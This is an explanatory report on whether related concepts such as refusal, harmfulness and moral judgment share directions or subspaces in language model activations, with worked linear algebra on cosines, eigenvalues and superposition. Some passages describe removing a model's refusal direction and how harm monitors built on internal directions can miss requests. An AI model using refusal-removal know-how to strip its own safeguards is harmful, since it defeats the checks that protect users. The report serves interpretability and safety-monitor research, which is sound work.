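# Do related concepts share a low-dimensional subspace in language models, or have separate orthogonal directions?

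## How language models represent concepts as directions

Suppose a user asks a chat assistant for help with a burglary. The language model behind the assistant will decline. If asked about the request, it will usually answer that helping could cause harm, and it will agree that burglary is wrong. These three reactions could come from one internal signal, or from three unrelated signals that tend to occur together because harmful requests are mostly unethical too and models learn to refuse them. The signals could also partly overlap.

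Researchers often treat a concept as a direction in the space of a model's internal activations, which makes the question precise. Two directions can coincide, be orthogonal or lie anywhere in between, and the angle between them is easy to compute. For example, Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, built directions for refusal, moral judgment and moral content and compared them this way. Interpreting such a comparison requires knowing where the directions come from and a little linear algebra.

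### Activations and the residual stream

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the usual architecture of language models, each layer has an attention component, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a small feed-forward network, which works on each token separately. Both components compute an update and add it to the vector instead of replacing the vector.

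*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream. At any layer, it is the sum of the token's original vector and everything that earlier layers have added. It has hundreds of coordinates in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole space, along with all the matrices that interact with it, without changing the model's behavior, so the individual coordinates have no special status. This is one reason to look for concepts in directions rather than in single coordinates.

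Here, an activation is the value of the residual stream at one token and one layer. Each token can attend to earlier tokens, so the activation at a late token can hold information about all the text before it. Chat models wrap the user's message in a fixed template. The last template token before the model's answer, which we call the decision token, is a natural place to look for a decision to refuse. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang et al., 2025) examines both this token and the last token of the user's instruction, since the full request is available at both.

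A direction belongs to a particular layer and token position. Researchers often reuse a direction unchanged in other layers because the vectors have the same number of dimensions throughout the model. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that two spaces with the same number of dimensions are not necessarily the same space, and that moving a direction between them requires an explicit map.

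### From examples to a direction

To find a concept's direction, researchers usually start with a contrast set, which is two groups of inputs meant to differ only in that concept. They run both groups through the model, average each group's activations, and subtract one average from the other. The resulting vector, called the difference in means, is the simplest kind of concept direction. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions to compute one such vector for every layer and every template token after the instruction.

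Suppose the residual stream had only two coordinates. Two harmful requests produce the activations (3, 6) and (5, 4), whose mean is (4, 5). Two harmless ones produce (0, 2) and (2, 0), whose mean is (1, 1). The difference in means is (3, 4). Its length is √(3² + 4²) = 5, and dividing by 5 gives the unit direction (0.6, 0.8).

To read the concept from an activation, we project the activation onto this direction by taking their inner product, which means multiplying the matching coordinates and adding the products. The harmful average gives 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 5 = 6.4 and the harmless average gives 1.4, so a simple monitor could put its threshold halfway between them, at 3.9. A new request with the activation (2, 3) gives 3.6, which is just on the harmless side.

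Steering uses the same direction to change an activation. Adding half of the difference in means, (1.5, 2), moves the new request to (3.5, 5), where the reading is 6.1. If later layers use the information along this direction, the model's behaviour should change too. Zhao and colleagues tried this with harmless requests, such as how to "kill the lights" in a room. When they steered along a harmfulness direction and asked whether the prompt could cause harm, the model tended to answer that it could.

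A direction computed from contrasting examples may not capture only the concept it is named after. Arditi and colleagues obtained their refusal direction by contrasting harmful with harmless instructions. Zhao and colleagues used the same kind of contrast to obtain their harmfulness direction, but took activations from the end of the instruction instead of the template. Reblitz-Richardson's refusal direction contrasts requests that the model refuses with requests that it accepts. Since chat models refuse most openly harmful requests, any of these contrasts can pick up both harmfulness and refusal. Two directions may therefore look similar because their examples overlap, or different because they come from different tokens.

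Another common way to find a direction is to train a linear probe, a simple classifier that computes w · h + b, where h is the activation, w is a list of learned weights and b is a learned constant. The sign of the result determines which of two groups the input is assigned to. Training adjusts w and b to separate the groups as well as possible. The weights also form a vector, but it generally differs from the difference in means. If the second coordinate varies widely among harmful requests for reasons unrelated to harm, a probe will tend to give it little weight, whereas the difference in means doesn't adjust for that variation.

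Probes can also learn more than the concept in their label. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) gives the example of a data set in which French text is disproportionately about men. A probe for French trained on that data could include some information about gender. Results also depend on how the concept is defined. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment on a model trained on records of Othello games. Linear probes for black against white pieces were right 62 to 75% of the time, while probes for "my" piece against "your" piece reached 99%. A researcher who had tried only the first pair of labels might have concluded that the model had no linear representation of the board.

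A successful probe shows that a concept can be read from a model's activations, but Lee and colleagues stress that this does not show that the model uses that information. Testing whether it does requires an intervention such as steering. Yao and colleagues also warn that comparing a steering vector with probe weights by angle assumes that the scales of the activation coordinates are meaningful. A steering vector is added to an activation, while probe weights are used to compute a reading from one. If the scale of a coordinate doubled, the matching entry of the steering vector would also double, but the matching probe weight would have to halve to give the same reading.

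### Angles, independence and dimension

The standard measure of agreement between two directions is the cosine, the inner product divided by both lengths:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The cosine of the angle between two directions is 1 when they are parallel, 0 when they are orthogonal (at right angles) and −1 when they are opposite. In the two-coordinate example, suppose a second contrast set yields the refusal direction (1, 0). Its cosine with the harmfulness direction (0.6, 0.8) is 0.6, an angle of about 53 degrees. Steering by adding (3, 4) then raises the harmfulness reading by 5 and the refusal reading by 3. The reading along (0.8, −0.6), which is orthogonal to harmfulness, would not change, since 3 × 0.8 − 4 × 0.6 = 0. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) presents orthogonality as the ideal case for steering, in which changing one concept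 does not disturb another.

Linear independence is easy to confuse with orthogonality but is a much weaker property. Directions are linearly independent if none of them is a weighted sum of the others. For two directions, this means only that neither is a multiple of the other. The harmfulness and refusal directions above are linearly independent, with a cosine of 0.6. So are (1, 0) and (100, 1), whose cosine is 0.99995. Orthogonal directions are always linearly independent, but linearly independent directions need not be even close to orthogonal. Directions estimated from real activations will almost never be exact multiples of each other, if only because the estimates are noisy, so finding that two of them are linearly independent adds almost no information.

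The span of a family of directions is the set of all their weighted sums, and its dimension is the smallest number of directions that can generate it. The directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 0) all lie in one plane, so their span has dimension two, even though no two are parallel and the first two are orthogonal. Ten mutually orthogonal directions always span ten dimensions. A large enough family therefore cannot be mutually orthogonal and also lie in a subspace of few dimensions. But "sharing a subspace" can mean several things, and some of them are compatible with large angles between the directions.

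### The linear representation hypothesis

Behind these methods stands the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that neural networks represent concepts as directions in activation space. In its additive form, an activation is a sum of concept directions, each multiplied by the strength with which its concept is present:

h = x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …

Here W₁ and W₂ are directions and x₁ and x₂ are strengths. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah separates two claims in this formula. The first is that each concept has a single dimension. The second, which he considers deeper, is that concepts combine by addition and grow stronger by scaling. The second claim could hold even for a concept that needs several dimensions.

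Lee and colleagues distinguish a strong form of the hypothesis, that all the features a network uses are linear directions, from a weak form, that some are. The strong form has clear counterexamples, such as the days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle. The weak form is hard to refute, because a defender can always reply that a feature that turns out not to be linear was not one of the "some". Lee and colleagues therefore want each claim to specify one model, one place in it, one feature and one data set. That standard seems right for the question here too, because a cosine between refusal and harmfulness in one model's middle layers is evidence only about that setting until someone repeats the measurement elsewhere.

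Neither form fixes the angle between two concepts. Olah notes that orthogonal or nearly orthogonal directions are sufficient for concepts to add up cleanly, but not strictly necessary. Yao and colleagues note that none of the common formulations of the hypothesis needs an inner product, and angles are undefined without one. Researchers introduce angles when they gather evidence by computing cosines.

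Park and colleagues show that training does not determine the angles between a model's word vectors. At its last layer, a model computes the probability of each word from the inner product of two vectors, one for the context and one for the word. If we transform the word vectors by any invertible matrix and apply the compensating change to the context vectors, the angles can change but the probabilities stay the same. Training depends on the vectors only through these probabilities, so it does not distinguish between the two versions. In the running example, halving the second coordinate turns the orthogonal pair (3, 4) and (4, −3) into (3, 2) and (4, −1.5), with a cosine of about 0.58. The two vectors are still linearly independent, so they still span the plane. Park and colleagues therefore choose an inner product that makes concepts that can vary separately, such as the language of a text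 and the gender of the person in it, orthogonal by definition.

Lee and colleagues stress that the argument covers only the last layer, whereas most experiments find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers. The argument means that a cosine of zero needs further support before anyone reads it as a fact about meaning, though it does not make every cosine from a middle layer arbitrary.

### What depends on the answer

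In 2024, Arditi and colleagues tied refusal in 13 open chat models to a single direction, but later papers dispute whether that direction fully explains refusal. The dispute matters in practice because developers can use these directions to build monitors and steering vectors. A harmfulness monitor measures one direction and a refusal monitor measures another, while a steering vector changes whatever the model represents along its own direction. One of these tools can replace another only if their directions are interchangeable.

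In the toy example, if a request moves the activation from the harmless average (1, 1) to (1, 5), the harmfulness reading rises from 1.4 to 4.6, above the threshold of 3.9, while the reading along the refusal direction (1, 0) stays at 1. A developer who mistook the refusal monitor for a harm detector would miss the request. Ordinary test data might not reveal the mistake, because the two readings will rise and fall together, even if their directions are orthogonal, as long as the model refuses most harmful requests and accepts most harmless ones. They will stop moving together only on the unusual inputs that a monitor is needed for.

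Zhao and colleagues argue that harmfulness and refusal are separate, and they built a monitor called Latent Guard on that premise. It classifies requests by the model's internal representation of harmfulness. They report that it matches or beats Llama Guard 3 8B, a separate model fine-tuned for the task, across several methods of bypassing a model's refusals. They also propose it as a remedy for over-refusal, in which a model turns down harmless requests. A refusal monitor would not help with over-refusal because it would flag the same requests that the model had wrongly refused.

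## What it means for related concepts to share a subspace

The claim that harmfulness and refusal "share a subspace" could mean at least four things. The two directions might overlap. They might belong to a family of concepts whose directions fit in fewer dimensions than there are concepts. Each direction in the family might combine a component common to all of them with one specific to its concept. Or changing one concept might change the other. These claims are easy to confuse because a single measurement, such as a cosine of 0.5 between the two directions, is compatible with all of them.

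### Four claims and what would refute them

The overlap claim is that two directions have a nonzero cosine. This is almost always true, because a cosine computed from real activations is practically never exactly zero. A more useful claim is that the cosine is further from zero than the cosines between unrelated directions in the same activations. A precise measurement within the range of those unrelated cosines would refute it.

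The dimension claim is that the directions for k concepts span fewer than k dimensions, which means that at least one direction is a weighted sum of the others. Refuting it requires showing that no weighted sum of the directions comes close to cancelling out. Noise makes this harder, because ten noisy estimates of directions in a plane will span ten dimensions. The part of each direction outside the plane has to be larger than the noise to count as evidence against the claim.

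According to the shared-component claim, each direction is the sum of a vector common to the whole family and a private part. Without further conditions, this is true of any family, since we can choose any vector as the common one and call the remainder private. The claim becomes testable if the private parts must be orthogonal to the common vector and to one another. If all the directions also point the same way along the common vector, every pair must have a positive cosine. A pair of concepts with a cosine of zero would then refute the claim, as would two clusters of concepts that are close within each cluster but unrelated across them.

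The dependence claim is that changing one concept changes the other. An intervention that clearly changes the first concept but not the second would refute it, provided the experiment could have detected a change. Angles alone cannot show whether the claim is true, because it is about what the model computes. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson found that the cosine between refusal and moral judgment at the decision token was 0.10 in the chat model OLMo-3 and 0.08 in Llama-3.1, far below the 0.41 and 0.51 that unrelated directions could reach at that token. Yet removing refusal barely affected moral judgment in OLMo-3, while in Llama it lowered the accuracy of moral judgments from 0.75 to 0.60. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) also concludes from interventions that orthogonal directions can still interact in later layers.

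### Why two concepts are not enough

Any two directions that are not parallel span a plane, so refusal and harmfulness would share a two-dimensional subspace even if they were unrelated, as would refusal and the French language. A shared subspace becomes informative only when we add a third concept and check whether its direction lies in the same plane.

Suppose the directions for refusal and harmfulness are (1, 0, 0) and (0.6, 0.8, 0). If the direction for moral judgment is (0.8, 0.6, 0), all three lie in one plane. If it is (0.48, 0.36, 0.8), only 0.48² + 0.36² = 36% of its squared length lies in that plane. A random direction in a space of d dimensions has on average 2/d of its squared length in any given plane, which is close to zero in a language model.

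Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, ran a test of this kind on OLMo-2 1B, a small model with 2,048 coordinates in its residual stream. The study used linear probes to find a direction for each of the six categories of moral foundations theory in psychology (care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity), and for each type of dilemma that sets two categories against each other. In one dilemma of care against authority, a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following protocol would mean hours more pain. If the model represented a dilemma as a mixture of the two categories in conflict, the dilemma's direction would lie in the plane spanned by those categories' directions. Averaged over layers, about 9% of its squared length lay in that plane, compared with 4% for planes of two categories that the dilemma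 did not involve and the 0.1% expected for a random direction. This suggests that the two categories contribute to the dilemma's direction, but that the model does not represent the dilemma mainly as a mixture of them.

Any number of concepts can be mixtures of the same two orthogonal axes, so finding two concepts with orthogonal directions is not evidence against a shared plane. For example, if directions are spread around a plane, the one at 0 degrees is orthogonal to the one at 90 degrees, and the one at 20 degrees is orthogonal to the one at 110 degrees.

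The pairs cannot all be orthogonal, however, if k directions lie in d dimensions and k is larger than d. The average squared cosine over all pairs is then at least

(k − d) / (d(k − 1))

This is the Welch bound, which *Quasi-Orthogonality and Polysemy* (2025) applies to language models. For three directions in a plane, the bound on the squared cosine is 1/4, so at least one pair must have a cosine of 0.5 or more in absolute value. For ten directions, the bound is 0.44, or a cosine of about 0.67.

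The bound becomes much weaker as the number of dimensions grows. For 100 directions in 50 dimensions, it is about 0.01, which corresponds to a typical cosine of only 0.1. A researcher who measured cosines that small among 100 concepts might well call them nearly orthogonal, even though all 100 could fit in 50 dimensions. Small cosines are good evidence against a shared plane, but not against a shared subspace in general. To test for a shared subspace, we have to look at all the directions together.

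### The matrix of cosines

Suppose we scale k concept directions to length 1. Their cosine matrix is the k-by-k table whose entry in row i and column j is the cosine between directions i and j, so its diagonal entries are all 1. This matrix fully determines how the directions lie relative to one another.

The eigenvalues of the matrix of cosine similarities between the k directions show how many dimensions the directions span. An eigenvector is a list of k weights, one per direction, that the matrix multiplies by a constant, called the eigenvalue. If the squares of the weights add up to 1, the eigenvalue equals the squared length of the weighted sum of the directions, so it can't be negative. A large eigenvalue means the directions reinforce one another when added with those weights. An eigenvalue of zero means they cancel exactly, so at least one direction is a weighted sum of the others.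 The number of nonzero eigenvalues, called the rank, is the dimension of the span. The eigenvalues always add up to k.

Take three directions in a plane at 0, 60 and 120 degrees. The cosine is 0.5 between neighbours and −0.5 between the first and the last:

| | 0° | 60° | 120° |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 60° | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 120° | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The middle direction is the sum of the other two, since (1, 0) + (−0.5, 0.866) = (0.5, 0.866). The weights (1, −1, 1) therefore make the three directions cancel, which gives an eigenvalue of 0. Multiplying the matrix by (1, 1, 0) gives (1.5, 1.5, 0), so 1.5 is another eigenvalue. The third must also be 1.5, because the three eigenvalues add up to 3.

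Three directions can also have a cosine of 0.5 between every pair, such as (1, 1, 0), (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), each divided by √2. Every row of their matrix of cosines adds up to 2, so the weights (1, 1, 1) give an eigenvalue of 2. The weights (1, −1, 0) and (0, 1, −1) both give 0.5. None of the eigenvalues is zero, so these directions span three dimensions. For three mutually orthogonal directions, every off-diagonal entry is zero and all three eigenvalues are 1.

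| Three directions | Cosines | Eigenvalues | Rank | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At 0, 60 and 120 degrees in a plane | 0.5, 0.5, −0.5 | 1.5, 1.5, 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Every cosine 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 2, 0.5, 0.5 | 3 | 2 |
| Mutually orthogonal | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 3 |

The first two families differ only in the sign of one cosine, and reversing directions cannot turn one family into the other. Reversing a direction, for example by subtracting the harmful average from the harmless one instead of the other way round, changes the sign of two of the three cosines, so their product stays the same. That product is −0.125 in the first family and 0.125 in the second.

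### What the participation ratio measures

Rank is an awkward measure for real data because any small error turns an eigenvalue of zero into a small positive one. The participation ratio is a softer count:

participation ratio = (sum of the eigenvalues)² / (sum of the squared eigenvalues)

If D eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, the participation ratio is D. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, point out that adding one tiny eigenvalue raises the rank by one but hardly changes the participation ratio. The ratio never exceeds the rank, so it is a lower bound on the number of dimensions.

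This softer count can give the same value for families that span different numbers of dimensions, as the table shows. For the directions in a plane, the ratio is 3² / (1.5² + 1.5²) = 9 / 4.5 = 2. For the family in which every cosine is 0.5, which spans three dimensions, the ratio is also 3² / (2² + 0.5² + 0.5²) = 9 / 4.5 = 2.

This is not a coincidence. The eigenvalues of a cosine matrix add up to k, and for any symmetric matrix the squared eigenvalues add up to the sum of the squared entries. For k directions of length 1 we therefore have

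participation ratio = k² / (sum of all squared cosines)

where the sum runs over the whole matrix, including the ones on the diagonal. Both families have three ones on the diagonal and six other entries whose square is 0.25, which gives 9 / (3 + 1.5) = 2. Squaring discards the signs, and the sign of one cosine was the only difference between the families. The participation ratio of a set of directions thus contains exactly the same information as their average squared cosine. A paper that reports both has reported one finding twice.

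The Welch bound also follows from the formula. Any k directions in d dimensions have at most d nonzero eigenvalues, so their participation ratio is at most d and their squared cosines add up to at least k²/d. *Geometry of the Welch Bounds* (2009) shows that the sum reaches this minimum exactly when the nonzero eigenvalues are equal, as they are for the directions at 0, 60 and 120 degrees.

Papers also use the name "participation ratio" for quantities that don't measure how many dimensions a family of concepts shares. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*, applies the formula to the covariance of activations at one token position. The result, roughly 9 to 15 at the decision token of four chat models, is an effective count of the dimensions in which activations vary across inputs. *From Stories to Features* (2026), which builds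 directions for 1,036 concepts, applies a version of the formula to the coordinates of a single direction. The median is in the hundreds, so a typical direction is spread over hundreds of coordinates, though it still spans only one dimension.

### A shared component

The family in which every cosine is 0.5 is an example of a more general pattern. Suppose that each direction uᵢ consists of a common unit vector m and a private unit vector pᵢ:

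uᵢ = √s · m + √(1 − s) · pᵢ

The private vectors are orthogonal to m and to one another. The squared length of uᵢ is s + (1 − s) = 1, so s is the share of the squared length that comes from the common vector. In the inner product of two different directions, every term involving a private vector is zero, which leaves √s · √s = s, so the cosine between any two different directions is s.

The cosine matrix has ones on the diagonal and s everywhere else. Each row adds up to 1 + (k − 1)s, so equal weights on all the directions give that value as an eigenvalue. Any weights that add up to zero cancel the common vector and leave only private parts, which gives the eigenvalue 1 − s. There are k − 1 independent ways to choose such weights. The eigenvalues are thus

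1 + (k − 1)s, once, and 1 − s, k − 1 times.

*On the Log Determinant of Sample Correlation Matrices under Gaussianity* (2026) gives the same eigenvalues for a one-factor model in statistics, in which a single hidden variable contributes to every measurement. The algebra also works for negative cosines, down to a limit of −1/(k − 1) for k directions, where *The Double-Constant Matrix, Centering Matrix and Equicorrelation Matrix* (2021) shows that the eigenvalue for equal weights reaches zero. For three directions the limit is −0.5, which is the cosine we get by reversing the middle direction in the plane example. But a share of a squared length cannot be negative, so the directions in the plane have no shared component in the sense of this model.

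If s is less than 1, every eigenvalue in the shared-component model is nonzero, so the family spans all k dimensions, however large the common part is. A shared component with orthogonal private parts is therefore an alternative to a low-dimensional subspace, though researchers might describe either as "shared structure".

Suppose ten directions each get half of their squared length from a common vector. One eigenvalue is 5.5 and the other nine are 0.5, so the participation ratio is 100 / 32.5, or about 3.1. Ten directions spread evenly through a three-dimensional subspace have three eigenvalues of 3.33 and seven zeros, which gives a ratio of 3. "About three effective dimensions" would describe both cases, so telling them apart requires the full list of eigenvalues. Adding concepts does little to separate the two cases, because the ratio in the shared-component model approaches 1/s² as the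 family grows, where s is the shared fraction of squared length. With s = 0.5, the ratio stays below 4 even for a thousand concepts that span a thousand dimensions.

The difference matters for steering. If each concept has a private part pᵢ, adding pᵢ to an activation changes the reading for concept i without changing any other reading in the family. In the plane example, the middle direction is the sum of the other two, so its reading is always the sum of their readings, and no steering vector can change it while holding both of them fixed.

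### Finding a shared component in practice

Some analyses subtract the average direction before counting dimensions, which hides any shared component. In the shared-component model, this step leaves k − 1 equal eigenvalues of 1 − s and one zero, so the participation ratio is k − 1 whatever the value of s. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) notes more generally that the participation ratio of mean-centred data measures spread around the mean, not the mean itself.

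For example, Reblitz-Richardson centred the directions for the six moral categories and needed five components to explain 90% of their variance at every layer. Five is the maximum for six centred directions, and the count was also five before training, when the model's weights were random. Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges that the result shows only that the directions have not collapsed into one or two dimensions.

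The uncentred cosines are more informative. In one middle layer they range from 0.19 to 0.33, with an average of 0.26. From that average, the shared-component model predicts that the largest eigenvalue makes up (1 + 5 × 0.26) / 6, or about 38%, of the total, which matches the measured 37.9%. The evidence for the model is that the cosines are all positive and similar in size. The eigenvalue match is not separate evidence, because when the cosines are similar, their average nearly determines the largest eigenvalue. The six measured directions span six dimensions, since the smallest eigenvalue of their cosine matrix is above 0.5, even though the matrix's participation ratio is only about 4.4.

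Reblitz-Richardson sorts possible results into collapse (an average cosine near 1), isolation (near 0) and integration (in between, with some structure), and places the moral categories under integration. The average alone would be a poor guide, because the three directions at 0, 60 and 120 degrees have an average cosine of about 0.17. That is in the range for integration, but they lie in a plane and have no shared component.

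A shared component can also come from using the same contrast set for different concepts. Suppose the activations for two unrelated concepts and for neutral text are three orthogonal unit vectors a, b and n. The differences a − n and b − n have an inner product of 1 and a length of √2 each, so their cosine is 0.5, entirely because the same neutral vector was subtracted from both. Reblitz-Richardson found an average cosine of 0.53 when six non-moral concepts, such as tense and topic, shared one set of neutral statements. The average fell to 0.013 when each concept had its own matched neutral sentences. The moral probes also used matched sentences, so their cosine of 0.26 probably reflects something the moral categories have in common, though this could still be emotional charge, which the control concepts did not isolate.

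The private part of each concept's direction could be noise. Random errors in a space of thousands of dimensions are nearly orthogonal, so six noisy estimates of a single direction would also have similar pairwise cosines below 1. *From Stories to Features* tests this by splitting each concept's stories in half and computing a direction from each half. If the private parts were only noise, these two directions would differ from each other as much as they differ from the direction of the nearest other concept. For every concept in three models, the distance to the nearest other concept was more than 2.4 times the estimated noise. Reblitz-Richardson's check on the moral categories was weaker, because it retrained probes on random resamples of the training pairs, and each resample reuses many of the original pairs, which makes agreement more likely. In the middle and late layers, the retrained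 probes mostly had an average cosine above 0.8 with the originals.

### Comparing two subspaces

Some concepts may need several directions, not the single one assumed so far, and a single cosine can then miss what two concepts share. *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models* (2026) uses "concept subspace" for the dimensions that encode one concept with several possible values, such as a person's profession. In this report, the term means the span of several concepts' directions. Principal angles can compare subspaces of either kind.

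The first principal angle between two subspaces is the smallest angle between a unit vector in one and a unit vector in the other. To find each later angle, we repeat the search among vectors orthogonal to those already chosen, until the smaller subspace has no dimensions left. In practice, we can skip this search, because if the columns of A and B are orthonormal bases of the two subspaces, the singular values of AᵀB are the cosines of the principal angles.

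For example, suppose one concept occupies the x–y plane and another the y–z plane. The planes share the y axis, so the first principal angle is 0 and its cosine is 1. The remaining directions, x and z, are at right angles, so the second cosine is 0. A researcher who represented the first concept by x and the second by z would measure a cosine of 0 and miss the shared axis. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) raises this objection to its own finding that two vectors are nearly orthogonal. To address it, the paper extracts ten predictive directions for each concept and computes the principal angles, which show no closely aligned directions.

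Papers often reduce the principal angles to one number. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) averages their cosines and compares the result with the average for 1,000 pairs of random subspaces. *Conceptors for Semantic Steering* (2026) averages the squared cosines over ten dimensions per concept. It reports an overlap of about 0.19 between sentiment and political leaning, 0.20 between political leaning and depression, and 0.34 between sentiment and depression.

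The mean squared cosine, like the participation ratio, leaves out part of the geometry. Two planes whose principal cosines are 1 and 0 have a mean squared cosine of 0.5, and so do two planes whose cosines are both 0.71, but only the first pair shares a direction. The overlap of 0.34 between sentiment and depression could mean that three or four of the ten dimensions are nearly identical and the rest are unrelated, or that all ten pairs of principal directions are about 54 degrees apart and the concepts share no direction.

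## Why related concepts might or might not be orthogonal

Theoretical predictions of the angle between two concept directions differ because they are based on different facts: the number of dimensions in the space, how often the concepts occur together, or whether one concept can change without the other.

### Random directions in many dimensions

Two random directions in a space of many dimensions are almost certain to be nearly orthogonal. If one of them lies along the first axis, the cosine between them is the first coordinate of the unit vector along the other. The squares of a unit vector's n coordinates add up to 1, so each square is 1/n on average. The cosine averages 0, and its typical size is therefore 1/√n. In Gemma 2B, a small open model whose residual stream has 2,048 coordinates, this typical size is about 0.02.

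*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* adds that the number of nearly orthogonal directions that fit in a space grows exponentially with its dimension, so a model has room for a great many concepts with small cosines between their directions. But this argument doesn't depend on what the concepts are, so it predicts a cosine near zero for related concepts only if training doesn't move their directions together or apart.

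### Superposition

A feature is any property of the input, such as mentioning a dog or being harmful. A model may need to represent more features than its activations have dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., 2022) proposed that networks do this through superposition, which means giving features overlapping directions. Some overlap is unavoidable once features outnumber dimensions, as the Welch bound shows.

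The toy model is a small autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input after squeezing it through a layer with fewer dimensions. The input lists the strengths f₁, f₂, … of the features. The network assigns each feature a direction wᵢ and adds up these directions, each multiplied by its feature's strength. To recover feature i, it takes the inner product of the sum with wᵢ, adds a learned constant bᵢ, and replaces any negative result with zero, an operation called ReLU:

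recovered fᵢ = ReLU(‖wᵢ‖² fᵢ + Σⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ) fⱼ + bᵢ), with the sum over all j other than i

The first term is the signal. The sum is interference from the other features, and it vanishes if their directions are orthogonal to wᵢ.

Suppose the directions for harmfulness and refusal have length 1 and a cosine of 0.3. When harmfulness has strength 1 and refusal has strength 0, interference makes the refusal reading 0.3 instead of 0. Adding a constant of −0.3 would remove this error, but would also lower the reading for refusal on its own from 1 to 0.7. If the cosine were −0.3, the interference would be negative, and the ReLU would set it to 0 without lowering the reading for refusal on its own. Training on this task therefore favours cosines that are small or negative.

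In the extreme case, two features share a single dimension, with directions 1 and −1. The hidden value is f₁ − f₂, so the network recovers both features perfectly unless they are active at the same time. If each is active on 1% of inputs, independently of the other, both are active on one input in 10,000. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that as such features become rarer, a ReLU decoder recovers nearly all the variance of both, while any linear decoder misses at least half the variance of each.

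Superposition causes little interference when features are rarely active together, but harmfulness and refusal often are. If two features were each active on only 1% of inputs, but always the same inputs, they would cancel every time if they had opposite directions.

### Features that occur together

*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson et al., 2026) argues that interference between correlated features can be useful. For example, if two features always have the same strength f, a network can represent both in one dimension by giving each the direction 1/√2, so the cosine between their directions is 1. The hidden value is then f/√2 + f/√2 = √2f, and multiplying it by 1/√2 recovers f exactly for each feature. Half of each recovered value comes from the feature itself, and the other half is interference from the other feature.

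Real features are not perfectly correlated. For two features with equal variance and a correlation of 0.9, a single shared direction captures 95% of the variance. The remaining 5% lies along the difference between the features, so merging them discards the information needed to detect when only one is present.

Prieto and colleagues trained autoencoders with hidden layers of different sizes on twelve artificial features whose correlations form a cycle, with each feature most correlated with its neighbours. When the hidden layer had fewer than six dimensions, the network arranged the features in a circle. Twelve directions spaced evenly around a circle are 30 degrees apart, so neighbours have a cosine of about 0.87. With six to ten dimensions, the network put the features in pairs pointing in opposite directions, and the ReLU removed the interference. With twelve, it gave every feature its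 own orthogonal direction. The correlations were the same throughout, so knowing how often two concepts occur together is not enough to predict the angle between their directions.

For their main experiment, Prieto and colleagues took the 10,000 most frequent words in Wikipedia text, leaving out prepositions and other very common words, and recorded which of them appeared in each block of 20 lines or paragraphs. Each word counts as one feature. The correlations between features are therefore realistic, and the researchers know in advance what the features are, which is not possible with a language model.

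With 200 hidden dimensions, the word directions formed clusters by meaning, such as verbs, proper names and sports. The clusters weakened at 800 dimensions but returned when Prieto and colleagues added weight decay. Weight decay, which is also common in training language models, penalises the sum of the squared weights. That sum is about 10,000 if each of 10,000 words has its own direction of length 1, but only 800 if the model relies on the correlations and projects the words onto an 800-dimensional subspace. Weight decay therefore favours overlap among correlated features even when the hidden layer is fairly large.

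The words for the months formed a circle, because January appears with February and December more often than with August. No two months were orthogonal. "Christmas" lay near the months it tends to appear with, so "December" helped the network recover it. The network relied on context even more for words related to the Beatles, which it recovered reasonably well in real text but hardly at all when they were the only word in the input. If a language model represented refusal in this way, its representation of refusal would depend partly on harmfulness, and would be least reliable when the model refuses a harmless request.

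Different families of concepts can also have different geometries in the same network. As Prieto and colleagues enlarged the hidden layer, the months became nearly orthogonal while the Roman numerals still overlapped. So even if two safety concepts are orthogonal in a model, its other concepts may not be.

Shared geometry can also arise without any correlation. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to give the compass direction from one American city to another, using each pair of cities only once. A linear probe could predict the cities' coordinates from the network's vectors, even for cities the probe had not seen. The network had learned coordinates because subtracting them solves the task. Similarly, a language model might compute both harmfulness and wrongness from a scale of severity. Their directions would then overlap regardless of how often the two concepts occurred together.

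These experiments used small networks, and Prieto and colleagues rely on earlier work for evidence that language models contain similar clusters and circles. *The Geometry of Concepts* (2024) provides more direct support, using features found by sparse autoencoders, which break a language model's activations into many learned directions, only a few of them active at once. Groups of features that are active together also lie close together, far more than they would if their geometry were random. This fits the co-occurrence account but doesn't show that co-occurrence caused the clusters, because features active together also tend to be related in meaning.

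### The causal inner product

Park and colleagues choose an inner product that makes certain pairs of concepts orthogonal. They call these pairs causally separable, meaning that each concept can vary freely while the other stays fixed. Language and gender are causally separable, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. English-to-French and English-to-Russian are not, because a word can't change from English to both French and Russian at once.

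To find such a causal inner product, Park and colleagues assume that separable concepts are uncorrelated across the vocabulary. If we pick a word at random from the list of all words, learning that it is French should tell us almost nothing about whether it refers to a woman. They then use

⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀ C⁻¹ v

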